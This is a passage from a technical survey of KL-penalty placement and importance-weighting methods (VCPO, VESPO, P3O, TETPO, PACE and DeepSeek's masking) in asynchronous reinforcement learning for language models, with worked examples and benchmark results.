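The remedy is to centre the KL term as well, by replacing h with h minus its mean under µ. The baseline then becomes the mean regularised reward, and the step at π* vanishes. In the loss, this means penalising the variance of h instead of its mean square:

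(β/2) Var_µ(h) = (β/2) (E_µ[h²] − E_µ[h]²).

Tang and Munos's remark is therefore correct for the centred penalty. It also fits two methods they cite, IPO and Contrastive Policy Gradient, because both compare pairs of responses and the mean of h cancels in the difference. It is not correct when someone adds h² to the loss without changing the reward baseline. Cao and colleagues' theorem leads to the same conclusion, since without exact sequence weights the baseline must equal V* at the optimum.

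Token ratios offer another way to preserve the optimum, provided that the penalty is in the reward. Weight each token's score by ρ_t and multiply it by R_π − b, where R_π is the regularised reward of the whole response. At π* this multiplier is the same constant for every response, and the ratio makes the average score zero after every prefix, so the expected step is

(V* − b) Σ_t E_µ[ρ_t ∇log π*(y_t | y_<t)] = 0

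for any b. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only updates with one weight per response. The update is still biased at other policies, as the two-method example in the section on ratios showed. Clipping some of the ratios breaks the argument for a general b, but with the group mean of R_π as the baseline every advantage is zero at π*, so clipping can do no harm there. As with RLOO on old samples, the trainer must recompute the penalty with the current π.

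### Experiments with fresh samples

Tang and Munos first compared the estimators on problems with 100 possible responses and random rewards, small enough to calculate the exact optimum. They used four samples per step and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the only aim was to reduce the divergence, differentiating k1 increased it, because the parameters changed at random. Differentiating k3 reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient. With rewards included, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to π*, and closer still with 16 or 64 samples per step. Differentiating k1 or k3 left the policy no closer to π* than it started. With k3, the policy approached the optimum for the reversed divergence, as the algebra predicts.

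The difference nearly vanished when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. With β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at the same KL divergence. Differentiating k1, which imposes no penalty, led to more divergence for the same reward, so the penalty did have an effect. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the KL divergence was nearly equal in both directions.

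In their last experiment, which was far from that regime, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence, with no reward. Differentiating k3 token by token made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. The sequence-level gradient worked faster still after subtracting a leave-one-out mean or dropping the log-ratios of tokens before the one being updated. Both the reversed direction and the missing effect on later tokens therefore matter when the two models are far apart. Ordinary RLHF usually starts with π equal to π_ref, so these problems arise only if training moves the policy far from π_ref.

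Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss with stronger penalties (β from 0.05 to 1). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with five fresh responses per prompt and the RLOO baseline. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama, although on average this term should act like no penalty. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

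Using k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than using k3 in the loss. The table shows the average relative improvement at β = 0.05 on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Model | Mathematics | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains look larger than Tang and Munos's result would suggest, but Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy at equal β. Accuracy fell as β rose for both placements, so part of the gap could arise because the same β restrains the policy less in one placement than in the other. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the reversed divergence during training, but neither explained the gap. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using no penalty worked best.

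Putting the KL penalty in the reward can still fail if GRPO then normalises the result. Yao and colleagues subtracted k1 from the reward, then divided by the group's standard deviation, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. They explain that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, so combining the penalty with the reward before dividing distorts both. For example, when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, and the division scales those differences up to the size of a real reward signal, however small β is. Shah and colleagues' RLOO runs did not divide by the standard deviation.

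Yao and colleagues' own method computes GRPO's advantage from the rewards alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This restores the missing effect on later tokens. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method scored 96.1% on MATH500 and 45.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 90.2% and 22.0% with k3 in the loss. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method scored lower on AIME 2025, at 42.2% compared with 50.9% with k3 in the loss.

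### Experiments with old samples

Shah and colleagues also ran the four placements in asynchronous training. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, the arithmetic game, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. These runs used Dr. GRPO and 16 responses per prompt, with a β of 0.005 on Countdown.

The ranking was the same as with fresh samples. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, and without a penalty. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward did better on every task in the evaluation of the MATH-trained model. These results support using a KL penalty more strongly than the on-policy runs, where the model often did better with a smaller penalty. However, Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the gap between training with and without the penalty.

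As Shah and colleagues state, none of the four updates is unbiased on old samples. In common practice, a penalty in the reward is weighted by the same token ratios as the rest of the reward, while a penalty in the loss isn't weighted by any ratio. The better result for k1 in the reward fits the earlier argument that this combination can preserve the optimum. But the comparison doesn't establish that as the cause, because k1 in the reward also accounts for later tokens and uses the intended direction of the divergence.

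Shah and colleagues mention the weighted k3 penalty but left it out of these runs because they were studying the divergence between whole responses. Comparing weighted k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward in asynchronous training, at equal divergence from the reference, would show how much the missing effect on later tokens matters in practice.

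## Asynchronous training with stale samples

In asynchronous training, the behaviour policy µ is a version of π from a few updates earlier, so the data improve along with the policy. Most recent work on this setting has dropped the KL penalty to a reference policy and relies instead on probability ratios, capping, reshaping or discarding the extreme ones.

### Where the lag comes from

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time because it doesn't wait for the slowest answer in each batch. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 seconds per synchronous update and 26 seconds per asynchronous one in mathematics runs on six GPUs.

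Researchers count the resulting staleness in updates, but in different ways. Huang and colleagues set a maximum lag. Their generator loads new parameters in the middle of a response, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The importance weight is still well defined because the generator records each token's probability when sampling it. In Shen and colleagues' tests, which split each batch into N parts, lags run from 0 to N − 1 and average 31.5 at N = 64. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) draws each response's lag at random between 1 and 32. The reported lags are therefore not comparable, and the change in π per update also depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

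Li and colleagues average the lag over a response's tokens and split it into the lag that builds up during generation and the lag that builds up while the finished response waits in a pool. Suppose the generator writes half of a response under version 10 and half under version 11, finishes while the trainer is at version 11, and the trainer uses the response at version 15. The generation lag is 0.5 versions and the waiting lag is 4 versions.

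Long responses increase generation staleness, the number of updates made while a response is being generated. A full pool increases waiting staleness, the number made while a finished response waits to be used. If the trainer uses 12 groups of responses per update and 96 finished groups are waiting, a new group waits about eight updates. In Li and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, waiting staleness grew as the pool filled, while generation staleness stayed roughly constant. Early learning was slower when they allowed staler responses, and slowest at their highest limit, eight updates.

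### When the generator and the trainer disagree

The generator and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities because they may add the same numbers in a different order or at a different precision. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to another expert.

These errors accumulate over a response. If the token ratios are typically off by 1% and the errors are independent, the log-weight of a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 1. The effective sample size of fresh data is then about 37% of the batch. Huang and colleagues used an on-policy reference value of 55% for tool-use training with responses of up to 12,288 tokens, compared with 100% for mathematics responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

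DeepSeek reduces the mismatch at its source in two ways. The trainer routes each token through the same experts that the generator used, which DeepSeek calls crucial for stable training of mixture-of-experts models. The system also stores which tokens top-p sampling kept at each position, and restricts π to those tokens during training. This corrects the ratio, because both policies can then produce the same responses, but the gradient is now that of the restricted policy.

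Staleness and software mismatch have different effects once training settles. If π has not changed for longer than the maximum lag, every waiting response comes from the current policy and, without a software mismatch, every ratio is one. Any method that gives such responses a weight of one, including an unweighted update, then follows the on-policy gradient on average. It therefore can't settle where that gradient is non-zero, however biased it is while π is changing. The danger of stale data is that training collapses before it settles. A software mismatch continues to bias the update after π stops changing.

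### VCPO: smaller steps on unreliable batches

Huang and colleagues introduced variance-controlled policy optimization (VCPO) in February 2026. It weights whole responses, caps each weight at 8, and adds two controls.

The first multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch's effective sample size and its on-policy value. This follows a common rule for adaptive optimisers, that the learning rate can be scaled in proportion to the square root of the batch size. In the three-response example with µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8), the effective sample size at the optimum is 14% of the batch, so the learning rate falls to 37% of its normal value. The gradient estimate then moves the policy less, but it is as noisy as before and still has the bias from the cap.

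The second control is a baseline that minimises variance. With score g and weight w, a response contributes w(R − b)g. When the weights are exact, b doesn't affect the average, so minimising the variance means minimising E_µ[w²(R − b)²‖g‖²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = E_µ[w²‖g‖²R] / E_µ[w²‖g‖²].

The trainer estimates both averages from the batch. Responses with both a large weight and a large score contribute most of the noise, so they also have the most influence on the baseline. In the example, starting from the uniform policy, b is 2.24 and the mean reward under µ is 1.24. The variance of a one-sample estimate is 0.11 with this baseline and 1.79 with the mean reward. Once the cap changes some weights, the choice of baseline also affects the average update, as in the earlier section on ratios.

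Calculating ‖g‖ for every response would normally require a second backward pass. Huang and colleagues avoid this extra pass by accumulating the sums of wRg and wg separately, then subtracting b times the second sum from the first. Their method lengthens a training step by 19% instead of 100%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks and compared VCPO with synchronous training.

| Test | Maximum lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
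|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Training also stayed stable at a lag of 128, although the speed gain had levelled off by a lag of 10. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also prevented collapse, but it slowed learning and reduced the final accuracy. This suggests that the benefit of adapting the step size to each batch doesn't come only from taking smaller steps.

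In a harder test with Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K at a lag of 12, VCPO remained stable while most alternatives collapsed, including GSPO and several caps and masks. Switching to a number format that reduces the software mismatch only delayed the collapse. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran this test on GPUs whose numerical errors can cause collapse even without lag, so it doesn't isolate the effect of staleness.

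VCPO uses no KL penalty. In one test at a lag of 12, Huang and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001 to the reward in the version that uses only capped weights. Training still collapsed, and peak accuracy was lower. The test kept the capped weights, so it does not show whether an update that relies on the penalty instead would have avoided collapse.

### VESPO: reshaped sequence weights

Shen and colleagues' VESPO, also from February 2026, replaces the cap with a smooth function. Weighting µ's samples by φ(w) has the same effect, up to a constant, as sampling from a distribution Q proportional to µφ(w). Shen and colleagues therefore choose Q first. They minimise

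KL(Q, µ) − α E_Q[log w], subject to E_Q[w] ≤ C.

The first term keeps Q close to the data, the second favours responses that π makes more likely than µ does, and the constraint limits the variance. The solution is φ(w) = w^α exp(−λw), where λ enforces the constraint. They rescale it to

φ(w) = w^c₁ exp(c₂(1 − w)),

so that a response with w = 1 keeps a weight of one. They use (c₁, c₂) = (2, 3) for positive advantages and (3, 2) for negative ones.

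| True weight w | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(w), positive advantage | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| φ(w), negative advantage | 0.006 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.04 |

No weight exceeds 1.24, so a single response can't dominate a batch, but the weighting is biased against the responses whose probability has risen most under π. A cap leaves those responses with the largest weight, whereas φ brings their weight back towards zero. In the three-response example, starting from the uniform policy with the mean reward as the baseline, the best response has w = 4.4 and φ(w) = 0.0006. VESPO's expected step is (+0.013, +0.018, −0.031), while the true gradient is (+0.222, +0.056, −0.278). The signs are correct, but the step is about a tenth as long and its largest increase is for the second-best response.

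For long responses, the function works mostly as a soft filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens whose ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, only about one response in nine has a weight between 0.2 and 2, and most of the others contribute almost nothing to VESPO's update.

The derivation explains the shape of φ but not the chosen exponents. Q lies between µ and π only for α between 0 and 1, and Shen and colleagues chose 2 and 3 by experiment. Using the same pair for both signs worked less well. With (2, 3), training became unstable because too much weight remained on failures that were already unlikely, and with (3, 2), learning slowed.

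In the staleness test described earlier, on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture of experts, VESPO averaged 70.0% accuracy at N = 4 and 61.8% at N = 64, where GRPO and GSPO were both below 50%. VESPO's advantage was much smaller on dense models. At N = 8, it tied with the best alternative on Qwen3-8B at 60.9%, and reached 28.3% on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 26.8% for GRPO. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether training later collapsed.

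The larger gain on the mixture-of-experts model may come partly from the software mismatch. In a separate test of that mismatch, VESPO without an engineering fix reached about the same training reward as GRPO with replayed expert choices, and VESPO with replay did better than both. With the same exponents, VESPO also came first on three programming benchmarks, averaging 63.0% against 61.8% for the next-best method. VESPO's objective is the reward with no KL term.

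### P3O: a cap that the batch sets

*Let the Batch Decide* (May 2026) describes P3O, a method Fakoor and colleagues adapted from a 2019 algorithm for games and simulated robots. P3O computes the effective sample size of the token ratios as a fraction e of the batch. It weights each token's score by min(ρ_t, e) and adds a penalty with coefficient 1 − e that pulls π towards µ. On fresh data without a software mismatch, e is one, so the penalty disappears and the gradient equals GRPO's.

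If e is 0.9, tokens with ratios of 1 and 3 both get a weight of 0.9, and a token with a ratio of 0.5 gets 0.5. P3O therefore never gives extra weight to tokens that are more likely under π than under µ. Capping the weights removes the largest source of noise, but also much of the correction for sampling from µ. The penalty adds a second bias, towards imitating the data, which grows as the ratios spread out.

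P3O bounds the noise only partly. It estimates the penalty with k3 on µ's tokens, without DeepSeek's importance weight, so the estimate is accurate only when π and µ are close. In Fakoor and colleagues' example, with π = (0.9, 0.1) and µ = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37 but the estimate averages 1.27. The penalty's gradient factor, (1 − e)(1 − 1/ρ_t), also grows without limit in magnitude as a token's ratio ρ_t approaches zero.

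The clearest result comes from a test of software mismatch, in which Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16-bit numbers but generated its responses with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. GRPO and P3O reached nearly the same peak reward at step 16, but GRPO then collapsed. By iteration 30, the model trained with GRPO answered 2.9% of AMC competition questions correctly, compared with 52.9% for the model trained with P3O and 22.8% for the untrained model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, neither method collapsed and their rewards were similar.

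They also trained Qwen3-4B asynchronously on GSM8K with a maximum lag of 10. GRPO, with behaviour weights capped at 5 in this experiment, was ahead midway through training, but P3O finished ahead with a reward of 0.607 against 0.510. They ran each configuration only once. In a sweep of GRPO's clip limit, the best setting matched P3O's training reward and the worst fell far below it, so P3O's main benefit may be that it needs less tuning.

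Another experiment shows a change that effective sample size cannot detect. The generator sampled at a temperature other than 1, but the recorded probabilities didn't include the temperature, so the ratios could not reflect it. Both methods collapsed at a temperature of 0.6. Effective sample size also stays the same when every ratio is multiplied by the same constant.

Fakoor and colleagues set the coefficient on the KL penalty for the reference policy to zero. The pull towards µ doesn't replace that penalty, because µ moves along with π and the pull vanishes on fresh data.

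### TETPO: tempered weights

In October 2026, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues proposed tempering each response's weight, which means raising it to a power α between 0 and 1. For each group of responses to a prompt, their method, TETPO, chooses the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target, which is 85% of the group in their experiments. A simple search finds this α because the effective sample size never rises as α increases.

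Once normalised, tempered weights are the exact importance weights for a policy between µ and π. This policy is µw^α = π^α µ^(1−α) divided by its sum over all responses, and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues call it the geometric bridge. The table shows it for the three-response example, with π at the optimum and µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8).

| α | Effective sample size | Distribution that the weights target |
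|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) |
| 0.5 | 33% | (0.398, 0.312, 0.290) |
| 0.25 | 73% | (0.203, 0.232, 0.566) |
| 0 | 100% | (0.075, 0.125, 0.800) |

At α = 0.5, the three weights change from 9.4, 2.1 and 0.04 to 3.1, 1.4 and 0.21. This more than doubles the effective sample size, but the worst response now makes up 29% of the target distribution instead of 3.5%. Raising the effective sample size to 85% of the actual sample size requires an α of about 0.18, which moves the target most of the way back to µ.

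GSPO's weight, the T-th root of the ratio, is also a tempered weight, with α = 1/T for a response of length T. TETPO instead uses one α for the whole group, so tempering doesn't change how the weights rank. The bridge is also the solution to VESPO's optimisation problem when the variance constraint is removed.

TETPO's exponent α must also be small for long responses. In the 1,000-token example, a large group would need an α of about 0.13 to reach the 85% target, which would make TETPO's update close to an unweighted one.

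The bias can change where training stops. Suppose that µ and α stay fixed, the objective is the plain reward, and the baseline b is the mean reward under µ. Setting the expected step on each logit to zero shows that the policy settles on the responses with rewards above b, in proportion to

µ_i (r_i − b)^(1/(1−α)).

For α = 0.5 this is (0.62, 0.38, 0), although the best policy, which always gives the first response, is also a stationary point, but an unstable one. If µ is then updated to match π, the mean reward rises to 2.31, which is above the second response's reward, and the next round converges to the best response. In this example, refreshing the samples removes the error, which would persist on a fixed dataset.

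The variance guarantee is stronger than the bias guarantee. Once the weights are divided by their group mean, their standard deviation is at most 0.42 with the 85% target, however far π has drifted. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues bound the gap between the expected rewards of the bridge and π, but only for a fixed α. They do not bound the bias from choosing α on the same data or from normalising within a small group. TETPO then applies PPO's clip to the normalised weights, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so it can still discard many responses.

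TETPO was tested on mathematics with groups of eight responses and lags of up to 32. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks over three runs. Among the alternatives, M2PO masks tokens with extreme ratios, and GEPO divides the probability of each response under π by a group average.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
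| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

The generator used top-p and top-k sampling but recorded the probabilities before truncation, so the ratios were approximate. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that the result about the bridge therefore doesn't strictly apply to these runs. The limit on the spread of the weights still applies, because it holds for any positive ratios. The KL coefficient was zero.

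### DeepSeek-V3.2: masking stale failures

DeepSeek's rule discards responses instead of reweighting them. It removes a response from the reward term if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) Σ log(µ(y_t | y_<t)/π(y_t | y_<t)) > δ,

where δ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the average drop in log-probability per token since sampling. It uses the probabilities that the generator recorded, so it measures staleness and software mismatch together. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that failures it has already moved away from can mislead it.

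Pushing down responses that are already unlikely is a common cause of instability, and the mask prevents it. PPO's clip prevents it only partly, because it works token by token and doesn't remove tokens in a failed response from the update if their ratios are still high.

The mask also biases the update towards imitation. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no division by the standard deviation. The advantages are +0.75 for correct responses and −0.25 for wrong ones, and they sum to zero. If the mask removes three wrong responses, the remaining five have a mean reward of 0.4, but their baseline is still 0.25. Up to scale, the update is the same as one computed on those five responses alone with a baseline 0.15 below their mean. Asymmetric REINFORCE introduces this kind of shift by design, but here the size of the shift depends on how many wrong responses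 have drifted far enough to be masked.

The threshold applies to a per-token average, so it is looser for long responses. With δ = 0.01, a failed 1,000-token response is dropped once it is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely under π than under µ. For a failed 10,000-token response, the factor is e¹⁰⁰.

DeepSeek observed that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, a related mask based on the geometric-mean ratio discarded every response. DeepSeek's mask can't do this when a group contains correct answers, because it never masks responses with a positive advantage.

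### Filtering the waiting pool

All these methods leave the lag unchanged. PACE, a September 2026 method from Li and colleagues, reduces it by discarding some finished responses before the trainer uses them. The rejection rate depends on how many groups of responses are waiting in the pool. If 100 groups are waiting and the target is 60, the intended rejection rate is 40%, smoothed over recent updates. When the pool is at or below its target, the rate falls towards zero so that the trainer doesn't run short of data.

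PACE rejects the groups with the highest staleness scores. The score counts waiting staleness in full, but multiplies generation staleness by a factor between 0 and 1. To set this factor, the generator recomputes the probabilities of an unfinished response after loading new parameters. The factor is close to zero if these probabilities have changed very little compared with those of other recent responses.

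The discount addresses a bias in the choice of prompts. Harder problems tend to need longer responses, which are generated by more versions of the policy, so rejecting the oldest responses removes hard problems more often than easy ones. In Li and colleagues' runs, filtering by raw age gave a higher training reward than synchronous training late in the run, but lower average validation accuracy. We would expect both if the training data had become easier. Unlike the bias from altered weights, this bias remains when π stops changing, because hard problems still take longer.

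The experiments use Qwen3-8B for single-turn mathematics and Qwen3-4B for mathematics with a code tool. The figures are accuracies averaged over six benchmarks, at the checkpoint where that average was highest.

| Method | Single-turn | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Filter by raw age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
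| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE's updates took 28 seconds, only 2 seconds longer than unfiltered asynchronous updates. Most of the gain with the code tool came from filtering by age, and the discount added 2 percentage points in each setting. These runs also used no KL penalty.

### Weighted and weight-free methods at equal staleness

The experiments with VCPO, VESPO, P3O and TETPO used no KL penalty to a reference policy, so they could not use a soft-value baseline in place of importance weights to preserve the optimum. Pessimistic objectives without importance weights, such as asymmetric REINFORCE, could still have been used because they don't need the penalty.

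In the domains where DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps a penalty, DeepSeek could have put it in the reward, subtracted the group mean and dropped the ratios.

None of the experiments on the four methods includes a weight-free update with a KL penalty. The closest comparison is Shen and colleagues' test of TOPR, which leaves only positive examples unweighted. At N = 8 on the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, TOPR averaged 48.7% and VESPO 70.0%. But their version of TOPR also normalises the weights of negative examples by length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

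The experiments in earlier sections conflict on whether importance weights help with stale samples. Arnal and colleagues' weight-free method did better than GRPO on stale samples, but in Li, Zhou and Lan's Countdown test, capped token ratios did far better than no weights. The baseline may explain the difference, since Arnal and colleagues' runs on Llama 8B also collapsed unless the baseline was lowered.

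TETPO makes this simple to test, because setting α to zero removes only the weights. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe this limit but didn't run it as a comparison. Running it on the same stale responses, once with the group mean as the baseline and once with a slightly lower baseline, would separate the effect of the weights from that of the baseline.
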